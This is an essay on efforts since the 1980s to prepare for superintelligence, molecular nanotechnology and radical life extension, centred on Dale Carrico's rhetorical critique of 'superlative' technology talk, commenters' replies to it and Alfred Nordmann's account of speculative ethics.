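# The case against preparing for superintelligence, nanotechnology and radical life extension in the abstract

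## Preparing for extreme technologies before they exist

Since the 1980s, small groups of engineers, philosophers and enthusiasts have tried to prepare the world for technologies that nobody yet knew how to build. Most of their effort has gone into three. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Molecular nanotechnology is the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for machines that build products by placing molecules one at a time. It is a much narrower idea than nanoscale science. Radical life extension means slowing ageing or repairing its damage enough to lengthen healthy life by decades or more.

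Superintelligence, nanotechnology and radical life extension all began as projections, meaning descriptions of a future technology by the powers it would have, with little about how to get there from the present. Preparing in the abstract means trying to make a technology turn out well based on a projection, without existing systems or institutions to work on. Critics, including the rhetorician Dale Carrico and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, think this is a poor way to get good versions of these technologies. Their criticism is easy to misread because the groups preparing for these technologies did several things at once, some of which are hard to object to.

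### Three projections

The statistician I. J. Good asked readers to imagine an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended. That machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers worried mostly about that condition, but Good concluded in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that human survival depends on building the machine early.

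*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, includes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Good (1962) outlined a way to build increasingly intelligent machines. Researchers would first build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times more to reach a baby's, and a little more to reach the baby Newton's. They would then educate the machine and ask it to design a larger one. Good granted that reaching the lizard's level was perhaps the main problem.

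In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) warned that greater-than-human intelligence was likely within thirty years. He based this forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come through AI, computer networks that "wake up", close coupling of people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. Vinge called the event a singularity, a point past which people must discard their existing models of the world.

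Drexler's projection came out of engineering, and the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, traces it to a 1981 paper. The plan was to redesign proteins, which are already molecular machines, to hold reactive groups of atoms in exact positions, and then to use each generation of machines to build a more capable one. Living cells were the proof that molecular machines can work. *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book, predicted that "assemblers" would build almost anything that the laws of nature permit, and that some would copy themselves. Molecular machines could repair cells, cure almost every disease and make ageing optional, but self-copying ones could also multiply out of control and reduce the living world to "grey goo". Drexler later replaced the swarms of assemblers with a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven, with much the same promised powers.

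De Grey, Ames and colleagues (2002), in *Time to talk SENS*, divided ageing into three stages: metabolism produces toxins, the toxins do damage, and the accumulated damage causes disease. They proposed removing the damage, because metabolism is too intricate to redesign and treating the diseases ultimately fails while damage keeps accumulating. They thought that current or foreseeable biotechnology could reverse every major category of damage, so indefinite postponement of ageing might be within sight.

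Aubrey de Grey, the gerontologist who led this work, then added an argument about how fast medicine would have to improve. In the age range where most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If medicine cut the risk at every age by 10 per cent a year, a person who grew a year older would face about 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99 times last year's risk, so the risk would stop climbing. If medicine improved faster than that, remaining life expectancy would grow as the person aged. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) called the threshold "actuarial escape velocity". On this reasoning, the first therapies need not be very good, because a 30 per cent gain in healthy life would give the first patients about twenty more years, in which researchers could produce the next gain.

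### The groups and what they meant by preparing

*Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023), a working paper hostile to the whole effective altruism movement, traces the movement to the Extropians, a libertarian subculture that formed around Max More in the 1980s. The Extropians wanted to speed up technologies that would let people transcend the human condition, an aim known as transhumanism, and many were openly hostile to government. By the late 1990s this reputation had become a liability. Nick Bostrom, David Pearce, James Hughes and others set up more sober bodies, including the World Transhumanist Association and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, to get academics and policymakers to take the subject seriously. Hughes advised in 2002 that transhumanists would win more support by stressing safety and fair access.

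The Foresight Institute was founded in 1986, the year Drexler's *Engines of Creation* was published. To prepare for nanotechnology, it published newsletters and briefing documents, held research conferences from 1989 on, and gave prizes for steps towards atomically precise construction. In February 1999 it held a workshop in Monterey, California, with twelve listed participants, including Drexler, to draft guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. The institute released a first public version in June 2000, when nobody had an artificial replicator or knew how to make one. The guidelines said that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Designers should make each device depend on a fuel or "vitamin" not found in nature, encrypt its instructions so that any copying error scrambles them, and program in a termination date.

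The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began in 2000 under Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who knew the early institute, remembers admirers who thought Yudkowsky might be the only person clever enough to work out how to make such an AI friendly to humans. Goertzel (2015) writes in *Superintelligence* that the problem came to look harder and the institute turned to recruitment, with essays and workshops on how to reason well, a spin-off centre for teaching rationality, and young mathematicians hired to prove theorems.

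Much of the preparation was writing and persuasion. Some was mathematics, and some was ordinary laboratory science that Foresight encouraged because it might lead to the extreme technologies.

The groups said they started so early mainly because the stakes were high and time was short. On the stakes, Gleiberman quotes Bostrom's 2003 calculation that colonising the local supercluster of galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) should take priority over speed, because losing that future altogether would be far worse than reaching it late. De Grey pointed to present-day deaths, noting that more than 100,000 people die each day of causes that almost never kill the young.

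Vinge expected the change to happen faster than any earlier technical revolution and to surprise even the researchers who set it off. He didn't think laws could hold it back, since any country that banned such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. He thought people could still set the initial conditions, but admitted that, as with starting an avalanche, "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is". Drexler reasoned in much the same way. A review of *Engines of Creation* from Foresight International, an Australian futures firm, summarizes his argument that competition drives innovation, a faster pace makes a fatal error more likely, and society has to get better at foresight because nobody can slow the pace.

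De Grey worried more specifically that a result in mice could cause upheaval decades before any human treatment existed. He thought human therapies were at least 25 years away and might be 100, but that with funding of perhaps $100 million a year, researchers could within ten years treble the remaining life of mice that had already lived two-thirds of their normal span. On that news, people would abandon dangerous but necessary jobs and spend heavily on staying alive. He argued that governments therefore had to set resources aside in advance, without knowing how long they had.

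### Projection, forecast and scenario

The critique does not apply to all work about the future, much of which is respectable. A forecaster names an event and a period, preferably with a probability, so that others can check the forecast's accuracy. Good's forecast about the twentieth century failed, and Vinge's still has four years to run. The failure of Good's forecast did not refute his argument about machines that design better machines, because the argument specified no date.

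Drexler regarded this independence from dates as a strength. *My Critique Of Drexler*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes him setting aside "the time-bound consequences of human actions" in favour of "the timeless implications of known physical law". This kind of study is called exploratory engineering, and its model is the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed on paper what rockets could do long before anyone reached space. The Foresight Institute likewise expects important technologies to develop up to the limits of physical law, but declines to predict how, when or at what cost. This is a reasonable way to find out what is possible, but anyone who wants to prepare needs to know much of what it leaves out, such as who will build the technology and what else will have changed by then.

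Scenario planners write several incompatible accounts of the future and look for decisions that would work in most of them. Stewart Brand, who did this for multinational companies, wrote in his foreword to Drexler and Christine Peterson's 1991 book on nanotechnology that futurists soon learn that "correct prediction is impossible". If a group prepares for only one projection, its plans may be useless if the technology arrives in another form.

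Risk assessors ordinarily start from a hazard that exists, or from a design complete enough to test, and estimate how often it will do harm and how much. The Foresight Institute acknowledged that it could not do this for nanotechnology. Its guidelines call for a substantial research programme to establish the nature, size and likelihood of the risks, which a risk assessor would want to know before writing any rules.

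One document can contain both projections and forecasts. De Grey's 2004 article projects the repair of all age-related damage, and it also makes a forecast about mice that includes a deadline and a budget. Showing that the projection is not knowledge doesn't count against the forecast, which people can check.

### Four features that come apart

Critics of this kind of preparation tend to object to four features together. The work is *abstract* when it concerns a set of powers and there is no existing system or institution to examine. It is *top-down* when planners start from a finished end state and reason back to what others should do now, instead of starting from a difficulty that people already have. It is done by a *small group* when a few people, largely chosen by one another, decide what the danger is and what would count as a good result. And it deals with an *extreme outcome*, something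 like extinction, the end of ageing or the end of scarcity. A contributor to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) pointed to this last feature in writing that the ethical questions about Drexler's machines come "framed in grand terms".

Some cases, a few of them invented, show that the features are separable.

| Case | Abstract | Top-down | Small group | Extreme outcome |
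|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules for self-replicating machines that nobody can build | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A public survey for asteroids that could strike the Earth | no | yes | no | yes |
| A conference of biologists on the risks of their own experiments | no | no | yes | no |
| A mass campaign against nuclear weapons | no | no | no | yes |
| A national programme to replace lead water pipes | no | yes | no | no |
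| An open web forum on what a pill that replaced sleep would do to working hours | yes | no | no | no |

The asteroid survey is the most important example here because it shows that a catastrophe's size does not rule out concrete work. Astronomers observe real bodies, compute their orbits and publish the figures, and other astronomers can find the mistakes. Few people do the observing, but they are not deciding for everyone what a good future looks like, since almost everyone wants to avoid an impact.

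The conference of biologists is modelled on the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where researchers discussed the safety of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The Foresight drafters took the official rules on recombinant DNA as evidence that advance preparation can work. Lewis (2009) thought the parallel was weak. The biologists had an existing technology and needed to show that they could use it safely, whereas self-replicating nanotechnology was a visionary proposal that was still decades off, and none of the next decade's research depended on rules for stopping replicators from escaping.

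Even the replicator rules do not fit the description perfectly, because the small group that drafted them tried to be open. It put the rules on the web, invited anyone to annotate them, and brought in Bill Joy, a prominent critic of the technology, to discuss a later version.

The features tend to go together in practice, plausibly because working scientists have little reason to join a field with nothing to test, which leaves it to people who already find the projection convincing. For example, according to the Foresight Institute's own history, the grey goo scenario put many scientists off Drexler's proposal because they did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible.

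Over a career, one researcher can also study equally extreme outcomes with different degrees of abstraction. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018) observed that early thinkers about advanced AI had no real systems to study, so they took humans as their model and abstracted heavily, arriving at a rational agent pursuing a goal. Drexler proposed starting instead from the AI systems that developers were actually building and asking what those could grow into. This approach involved much less abstraction, though the outcome under discussion was just as extreme. An objection to abstraction is therefore weaker against the later work, while an objection to small groups might apply as strongly as before.

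The thesis is that a small group working backward from an extreme outcome, with only a projection to go on, is badly placed to bring about a good version of it, and that people prepare better by solving present problems in public. Whether this is right depends on whether the mere possibility of a technology creates a duty to act now, how much anyone can know in advance about how it will develop, and how much of it must exist before people can usefully prepare. It also depends on whether a few people can say what would be good for everyone else, and whether their talk does harm in the meantime. These groups have been at work for decades, so one can also ask what they produced and what other kinds of preparation might have done better.

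## Dale Carrico's argument against "superlative" technology talk

The fullest case for this thesis comes from Dale Carrico, a lecturer in rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, who worked most of it out on a blog in autumn 2007, in long posts and replies to commenters. Carrico knew the people he was criticising. He was then a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Nick Bostrom had helped to found, and some commenters belonged to the groups he attacked. The posts are repetitive and often rude, but their argument is fairly stable. *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013), published in the journal *Existenz*, gives a more orderly version.

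Carrico, a rhetorician, asks what people are doing when they talk about superintelligence or the end of ageing, and how that talk affects them and their listeners. He mostly leaves aside whether the technology would work. Much of what is good in his critique comes from that choice, as does its worst weakness.

### What "superlative" means

Carrico calls talk about technology "superlative" when it both treats technology as having a kind of autonomy, as if it developed by itself, and gives it a "sublime significance" of the sort that people have usually looked for in religion. This is narrower than the ordinary English meaning, in which a superlative technology would just be an extremely powerful one. When a reader named Nick Tarleton challenged him in September 2007, Carrico (2007) replied in *Still More on Superlativity* that few people deny that technology is bringing big, sweeping changes,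 and that the word does not refer to them.

Carrico adds that such talk tends to borrow religious images and intuitions, and to serve needs that religion has customarily met, such as relief from alienation and a connection to something larger than one's own life. It also tends to stir up uncritical belief, groupthink and a craving for authority, and it often goes with contempt for the body and for people who live differently. He offers these as tendencies, so a speaker could fit the definition without showing all of them.

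The part about autonomy is the easiest to check, because it shows up in sentences such as "technology is accelerating". Carrico points out that technology is not a single thing that can accelerate. Some lines of research speed up while others stall, merge or die out, and all of them depend on people who fund them, regulate them and fight over them. His main example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, from which many futurists inferred that human-level AI must arrive sooner or later. Carrico answered that if researchers misunderstand intelligence, adding transistors will no more produce a mind than adding abacuses to a pile. He was right that a hardware trend alone proves nothing about minds. But computing power turned out to be a large part of what made AI more capable, so the example now weakens his argument about as much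 as it supports it.

The physicist Richard Jones, who was advising a British research council on nanotechnology, offered a definition that relies less on religion. Carrico (2007) quotes it with approval in *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* and the other posts of that October. On Jones's account, superlative talk starts from a real emerging technology, skips the issues it raises now and in the near future, and goes straight to the most radical projection, ignoring that experts dispute whether it is plausible. This test is more usable than Carrico's because a reader can tell whether a document has skipped the near future without knowing anything about its author's spiritual needs.

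Carrico concludes from his own definition that nobody can achieve superlative outcomes, because such outcomes are meant to be transcendent. This is true by definition, so it doesn't show whether anyone can build a particular machine. A superintelligent AI would still be a physical object with limits, and someone who expects one without expecting anything sublime from it falls outside the definition. Tarleton made roughly this reply, saying that he saw only a small amount of superlativity in the talk of people preparing for superintelligence.

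### Three attributes of God

Carrico's best-known idea is a schema that connects the three projections to three traditional attributes of God. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) also connects each projection to a real concern that people are already working on.

| Attribute of God | Projection | Real concern |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience (knowing everything) | Superintelligence | Warranted knowledge |
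| Omnipotence (power to do anything) | Superlongevity | Consensual healthcare |
| Omnibenevolence (perfect goodness) | Superabundance | Common wealth |

Warranted knowledge means beliefs that have passed the tests appropriate to them. Consensual healthcare is medicine that people choose freely and with good information. Common wealth covers public investment, shared resources and joint work on shared problems. Carrico thinks the theological attribute gives each projection its emotional force, while the real concern gives it whatever practical sense it has. If people come to live much longer, for example, it will be because of research, clinical trials and access to treatment, which already exist and don't depend on a promise of immortality.

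By 2013 Carrico had widened "superlongevity" to "supercapacitation", meaning the enhancement of human powers in general, and described each substitution in more detail. According to Carrico, futurists turn questions about network security and usable software into a project to build a friendly superintelligence. They turn questions about medical research and access to care into plans for enhancement, immortality or copying minds into computers, and disputes about welfare into a promise of machines so productive that nobody will need to argue about who gets what.

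The point about abundance is the most useful of these. If a desktop factory could make almost anything, somebody would still own the factory, the designs and the land it stood on. In 2007 Carrico mocked the idea that machines owned by the rich would end scarcity for everyone. An engineer can show that such a factory is physically possible without addressing who would own it or who would benefit.

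The theological argument is less convincing. Carrico notes that theologians have never reconciled the divine attributes, since a being that could do anything could hardly know in advance everything it would do, and a being with complete knowledge, power and goodness should not have allowed so much suffering. He thinks people who hope to become godlike inherit the same incoherence. But none of the three projections requires an unlimited quantity of anything. I. J. Good's machine only has to be better than people at designing machines, and Aubrey de Grey's therapies only have to lower death rates fast enough. Carrico partly concedes this by describing the "super" terms as tamed versions of the divine ones. His schema is best read as a hypothesis about why the projections appeal to people, and his evidence for it comes from enthusiasts' writing.

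Some of Carrico's reading is sharp. In Marc Stiegler's 1989 short story "The Gentle Seduction", a character named Jack says the singularity will bring problems nobody can imagine. He then describes the future in some detail, including immortality, a headband for talking to computers, and molecular machines that turn an asteroid into palaces. Carrico finds much the same list in books published over the next dozen years or so, and asks why the predictions changed so little if the future is supposed to be incomprehensible. Jones similarly worried that transhumanists had "just one fixed vision" and could not conceive of many different futures. This objection doesn't depend on religion. People who prepare for one future because they can picture it clearly make the mistake that scenario planners try to avoid.

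Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute, replied that most transhumanists had no strong attachment to a particular outcome. They wanted longer, healthier lives and a higher standard of living from safe, cheap products. Carrico answered that hundreds of millions of people want those things without joining a movement, so Anissimov must have left out whatever made transhumanism distinctive. In later exchanges he argued that the transhumanist goal is either ordinary progress in medicine, software and manufacturing, which needs no special advocates, or something at odds with that work.

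The religious transhumanist Lincoln Cannon rejected this dilemma in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (2009). He agrees that superlative talk is nonsensical and does practical harm, but denies that transhumanism depends on it. Some theologies describe gods who are still progressing, and a person can likewise hope for very large changes without believing in absolutes. De Grey's costed plan for mice supports Cannon's point, since it was neither a platitude nor an attempt at transcendence. Carrico's dilemma excludes such cases, where preparation is most likely to be sensible.

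### Five complaints and Tarleton's answers

Tarleton had objected that advanced AI or molecular nanotechnology might let a small group act largely regardless of what the rest of society wanted. Carrico agreed that sudden shifts of power matter a great deal, and expected malware and nanoscale techniques to cause many of them. But he denied that superlative talk helps anyone think about such shifts, and gave five reasons, which Tarleton answered one by one in the comments.

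Carrico first complains that "superlative" technology talk is too general. He says people argue about whether some distant, idealised machine is possible in principle, with few caveats, and rely more on logic than on practice. Tarleton agrees that facile discussion of feasibility is no good, but points out that how much anyone should worry about a technology depends heavily on whether it can exist.

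Carrico also objects that advocates credit these machines with such radical powers that audiences respond with irrational hopes and fears that have little to do with the technologies they actually face. Tarleton blamed the audience for these reactions. He said speakers should try not to provoke them, but some important subjects will do so anyway. That seems right, since an accurate warning about nuclear war would have the same effect.

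Carrico's complaint about politics is stronger. He says superlative talk plays down or ignores the social, cultural and psychological forces that shape what becomes of a technology. Drexler's exploratory engineering, for example, deliberately leaves them out. Tarleton answered that these forces matter less when a few people can develop the technology by themselves, but his answer depends on the assumption that they can.

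Carrico infers from all this that the conclusions of superlative talk are highly suspect. Suspicion is all he can justify, because bad habits of argument are a reason to check a conclusion but do not show that it is false. Tarleton called the inference a good rule of thumb that fails in this case, but his only reasons for making an exception were the technical claims in dispute.

Finally, Carrico complains that superlative talk shuts out or skews democratic deliberation, especially when it catches the public's attention or influences policymakers. Tarleton conceded that people who believe enormous disruption is near and highly probable may see little point in public debate. But he asked in which direction the talk was supposed to skew the debate, and thought it safer to deliberate a little about a technology before deciding to ignore it.

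A month later Carrico explained that he was describing a structural tendency, not accusing anyone of opposing democracy. Even a committed democrat can talk in ways that favour technical experts over everyone else. Anissimov asked what right Carrico would have to object if a majority chose to fund the kinds of AI and nanotechnology he disliked. He replied that he would accept the result and go on arguing against it. So he objects both to how such decisions get made and to the priorities themselves, and a perfectly democratic process would resolve only the first objection.

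### The archive, "futurity" and "The Future"

Carrico's alternative is to work on present problems. He says that when people teach, organise, campaign and analyse to deal with these problems, they build a "growing material archive" of responsible foresight, which later generations can draw on for problems that nobody predicted. He doesn't say exactly what the archive contains, but it presumably includes laws, institutions, trained people, working relationships and a record of what failed.

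In the October posts, Carrico told people who feared a hostile superintelligence to work for strict international conventions on automated weapons, shared monitoring of malware, an end to secret military budgets, and war crimes tribunals. All of these would be worth having even if superintelligence never came. They would also restrain corporations and armed forces, which Carrico thought were the most likely to build a superintelligence because only they would have the resources. He wanted a basic income partly because it would pay ordinary people to take part in solving problems together, and he thought this cooperation could produce more intelligence than AI enthusiasts noticed.

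This idea is attractive, and even people who prepare in the abstract use it, as the Foresight drafters did when they looked to the rules on recombinant DNA. It works best when the next problem resembles earlier ones and people survive their first mistakes with it. Experience with malware should help with an AI system that fails as other software does. It would help less with a system that nobody could correct after the first failure, a case Carrico does not discuss.

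The archive rests on a distinction between two ways of thinking about time. Carrico uses "futurity" to mean the openness of the present, in which many people who want different things share the world and nobody can predict what will come of their quarrels and cooperation. "The Future" is a single destination that a particular group describes from its own point of view, so it mostly reflects that group's present hopes and fears. Carrico thinks that people who devote themselves to The Future stop attending to those around them who have other plans.

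The distinction owes a lot to the political theorist Hannah Arendt. She used the word "natality" for the fact that people are born, each able to begin something no one foresaw. She held that every political act is likewise a new beginning, and that nobody can know all its consequences in advance. She also separated power, which exists when people act together, from violence, which relies on instruments and ends up treating people as instruments too. Carrico extends this to planning. He argues that anyone who treats history as a means to a chosen end also treats other people as means, so he calls the imposition of The Future a kind of violence. That is too strong for most of what the groups did, which was to write papers and hold conferences. It fits better where a group would impose its plan on everyone else.

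Carrico also draws on Arendt's essay on the conquest of space. She argued that whether a scientific achievement makes human life better or greater is not a scientific question, and that citizens have to answer it using common sense and everyday language. Scientists therefore have a duty to explain their work clearly enough for the people it affects to judge it. A group that privately works out what a good superintelligence would value has skipped this public judgment, however competent its members are.

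Carrico accepts some ways of looking ahead. He agrees that every science builds models, and that models give people reasonable expectations. He objects to trends and scenarios, which he regards as stories that only appear scientific. He thinks offering four alternative futures is hardly better than offering one, because somebody still chose which four to include. This criticism is harsher than necessary, since a planner who writes four incompatible scenarios acknowledges that at most one of them can happen.

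The openness itself also creates a difficulty, because if nobody can foresee the consequences of human action, nobody can foresee those of solving present problems in public, and the archive might turn out to be useless or worse. Carrico answers this in part by judging the process as well as the result. Carrico (2015), in *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms*, says that progress is always progress towards a stated end, that democratic progress means more equality among people who remain different, and that a technical change counts as progress only if its costs, risks and benefits fall fairly on those affected, as they themselves judge it. He refuses to call a change progressive if some people bore the costs and others got the benefits, even when he is one of the beneficiaries generations later. Jones, who was reading Carrico sympathetically, was more positive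 and thought that there had been progress, though better politics could have directed it better.

By this standard, public problem-solving is a better route partly because it is fairer. But fairness alone doesn't show that it is also safer, which matters most to people whose main aim is to avoid extinction.

### The argument in five premises

Carrico never sets the argument out in steps, but it can be put as follows.

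1. Projections are not knowledge. Showing that physics permits a machine does not tell anyone whether it will arrive, or when, or in what form.
2. Outcomes come from social struggle and not from design. What a technology does to people depends on who pays for it, owns it, regulates it and resists it.
3. A small group's vantage is partial. Its members mistake their own hopes and fears for everybody's, and miss what others would have noticed.
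4. Projection does harm now. It distorts public debate and spending, and helps people who are already powerful.
5. A better route exists. By solving present problems together and in public, people build up knowledge and institutions that will also serve for later problems.

Carrico concludes that people who want good versions of these technologies should work on present problems in public instead of preparing in the abstract.

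This conclusion is a comparison, so it depends on the claim that a better route exists. Without a better route, the other premises show only that preparing in the abstract is a bad method, and sometimes people have no other. The argument does not need the claim about present harm. If that claim were false, abstract preparation would be a waste of effort rather than a danger, and people would still have a reason to do something else. Nor does the argument need the claim about small groups, because even thousands of people from many countries, with a much wider view, would still be working from a projection.

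Even the claim that projections are not knowledge can be partly wrong. By 1939 physicists had good reason to think a fission bomb was possible. As one commenter on Carrico's blog recalled, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that year because he feared Hitler might get the bomb first, and later said he would not have taken part had he known the fear was unjustified. He knew the weapon was possible, but not who would build it. The premises about social struggle and partial vantage still apply in such cases.

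Losing the premise about social struggle would damage Carrico's argument more, because he uses it to explain both why projections are not knowledge and why public work should do better than expert planning. If a few people could build a decisive technology alone, as Tarleton thought they might, both explanations would weaken, but it would then matter even more whether those people could judge what was good for everyone.

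Carrico's own account of market fundamentalism is awkward for his argument. He blames it for much of the politics of his time, yet describes it as the never-popular doctrine of a marginal movement. If a fringe group can do that much damage, small groups have some influence over outcomes, and a better group might do some good. He can reply that influence is not control, and that no group gets exactly the world it planned. That premise is weaker than the one he usually states, but more believable.

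### Whether these beliefs are disguised religion

Carrico writes about religion at length, although none of the five premises mentions it. Readers tend to remember this part of the critique, and the believers tend to resent it.

Tarleton granted that dismissing whatever sounds religious is generally a good rule, but he thought "reality is under no obligation" to follow it. In his view, treating a technology religiously does not make it unattainable or even unlikely. A commenter using the name "Utilitarian" on the blog made the same point, arguing that people turn to homeopathic remedies and antibiotics from similar motives, so nobody can tell from the motives which of the two works. Utilitarian added that a critic could find religious features in environmentalism, socialism or the animal welfare movement, but that someone would still have to examine the substance of each.

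These replies are correct on the question of truth, but the resemblance to religion can still affect how far to trust someone's testimony. If a person badly wants to live forever, and belongs to a group whose members all want the same, their confidence that medicine will soon allow it deserves less weight than that of someone with nothing at stake. Jones made this narrower criticism when he attributed transhumanists' attachment to molecular manufacturing to group-think and wishful thinking. The criticism is a reason to discount enthusiasm and ask for independent evidence, but it doesn't weaken the evidence itself or make an engineer's calculation wrong.

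Carrico's considered position is more careful than his slogans. He says that the analogy with religion is useful but imperfect, and that as a cheerful atheist he has no quarrel with faith in its proper place. He distinguishes several kinds of belief, including scientific, moral, aesthetic and political ones, each with its own standards. He objects when people judge a belief by the standards of one kind and then use it as another. A group is free to enjoy imagining a superintelligent machine, but its members go wrong if they present that pleasure as a scientific finding or use it to justify asking for public money and authority.

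In this form, the charge is that these beliefs lack the scientific support that their use in policy requires, and the word "religion" adds little to it. That is a serious accusation, and anyone who wants to assess it must look at the technical evidence, as Tarleton had been asking.

Cannon, by contrast, proudly accepts the comparison with religion. He thinks a religious attitude lasts when others fade and moves people who would otherwise do nothing, so he expects something like transhumanism or Mormonism to outlast any ideology of eloquent moderation. Carrico would probably see this as confirming his fears about irrational passions. The argument has changed little since. Fifteen years later, in *A False Account of Transhumanism*, Cannon (2024) answered the neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín, who had called transhumanism a false religion, and wondered which religion Gómez-Marín thought was the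 true one.

### The refusal to discuss feasibility

Tarleton kept asking how likely it is that someone will build these machines within a few decades, and how much difference they would make. He said Carrico appeared to answer "not very urgent" without having considered the question. Another commenter defended Carrico by saying that nobody had shown, to the satisfaction of experts at large, that such machines were feasible. Carrico agreed but said this was not what interested him.

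Carrico answered that superlative talk matters for its effects in the present. He argued that people apply its assumptions, images and habits of thought to the technologies they already have, and that demands for technical debate draw attention away from this to a distant future. He compared the people in these debates to monks arguing about how many angels fit on a pinhead, who may be very clever and even make discoveries of a sort. The P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism* reproduces a summary in which Carrico says that the talk stirs up panic and greed, oversimplifies, and gives established interests an excuse to bypass public debate. Whether it has these effects is an empirical question, and Carrico mostly illustrates them without measuring them.

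The answer partly succeeds. A way of talking can do harm even if every prediction in it comes true, so Carrico can defend the premise about present harm without settling what is feasible. But how much the harm matters depends on how likely the predicted events are, just as whether a fire drill is worth interrupting everybody's work depends on how likely a fire is. A modest distortion of public debate is reason enough to stop talking about a catastrophe from AI if the chance of one is tiny, but people might reasonably put up with a lot of distortion if the chance is considerable.

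The same gap appears in Carrico's parody of arguments from small probabilities. A blogger had compared transhumanists to the lookout in a ship's crow's nest, who may be wrong about what is over the horizon but deserves enough attention for the crew to make contingency plans. Carrico responded by inventing a scientist in a jungle laboratory with a deadly fog. In the parody, if there is a 5 per cent chance that the fog is real, a billion dollars is a small price for stopping it, and if a billion deaths don't persuade anyone, the storyteller can make it five billion. This shows that a large enough imagined disaster will justify any expense once somebody has made up a probability. But it doesn't show whether the probability of trouble from AI is made up in the same way, and that can't be settled without discussing AI.

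To find out exactly where the two sides differed, Utilitarian listed ten points that seemed to make up Carrico's position. Utilitarian agreed that literal immortality and a world wholly without scarcity are radically unlikely, that nanotechnology enthusiasts pay too little attention to politics, and that transhumanists take mainstream scepticism too lightly. Utilitarian wanted evidence that talk of ending ageing puts people off useful research, and suspected that the success of cancer and HIV campaigners pointed the other way. Carrico's dislike of libertarianism seemed irrelevant to Utilitarian, who was not a libertarian. Carrico also gave existential risk a lower priority, which seemed to reflect a difference of values.

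That left four points of real dispute. Carrico thought superintelligent AI less likely than Utilitarian did, though it was unclear by how much. He also regarded the believers as religious, saw fear of AI as an outgrowth of worries about malware, and called the idea of an intelligence explosion transcendental. Utilitarian found the link with malware baffling and saw nothing transcendental about a machine that improves itself quickly for a while. The list ended with the remark that the arguments still in dispute gave no reason for a major change of plans.

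Carrico replied that he had no objection to democratic deliberation about risks, including existential ones. He would not discuss feasibility or dates until the advocates of superintelligence showed that they knew what "intelligent" meant. That is a fair demand to make of someone who claims to be close to building a superintelligent machine, but a poor reason to ignore the possibility. People can notice that a system outperforms them at one task after another even if they don't agree on a definition of intelligence.

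He also did not keep to his refusal. In the same reply he put the probability of two proposed routes to advanced AI close to zero. In 2013 he wrote that the champions of AI had always been wrong to expect it soon, and Carrico (2016) repeated that AI had "never yet arrived". These are claims about feasibility, or at least about the record that people use to judge it. Elsewhere he said that he did not claim to be certain that anything like the feared scenarios was impossible. He therefore relied on the probability being low and admitted that it was not zero, but declined to discuss how low it was.

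Without some estimate of feasibility, Carrico can't compare the value of preparing for superintelligence with the value of a weapons convention, yet his conclusion depends on that comparison. He also can't say when to change course. Utilitarian had asked which advances in AI would justify a serious effort to prepare, and suggested several, such as a program that could prove major open problems in mathematics. Carrico named none, and his advice was the same in 2016 as it had been in 2007.

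## From a possible technology to a duty to prepare

Because Carrico would not discuss how likely superintelligence was, he never looked closely at how people get from "this might come" to "we must act now". Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, examined that step in *If and Then* (2007). He was writing about nanotechnology ethics, a field whose practitioners debated mind-reading machines and people who never age. He thought that enthusiasts and opponents were making the same mistake.

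### How the "if" drops out

The mistake occurs in a sentence that begins with a technology that might exist one day and ends with a consequence that needs attention immediately. The sentence makes something improbable look inevitable, and "an imagined future overwhelms the present". Nordmann calls this mistake foreshortening the conditional, and he calls ethical debate that relies on it speculative ethics.

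Nordmann's clearest example concerns the end of ageing. He accepts that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who now questions whether research can bring about immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder. To reach that conclusion, somebody would first have to show that biology permits the treatment, that researchers could find it soon enough to matter, that the research under discussion leads towards it, and that the same money would not save more lives elsewhere. Any of these claims could be false. A person who doubts the research is also not withholding a treatment, because none exists yet.

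The accusation of murder is Nordmann's own wording. He quotes alongside it a milder remark by Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing one by defeating ageing. Someone can agree with that and still expect de Grey's research to fail. So the example shows how people could misuse de Grey's premise, without showing that he misused it himself.

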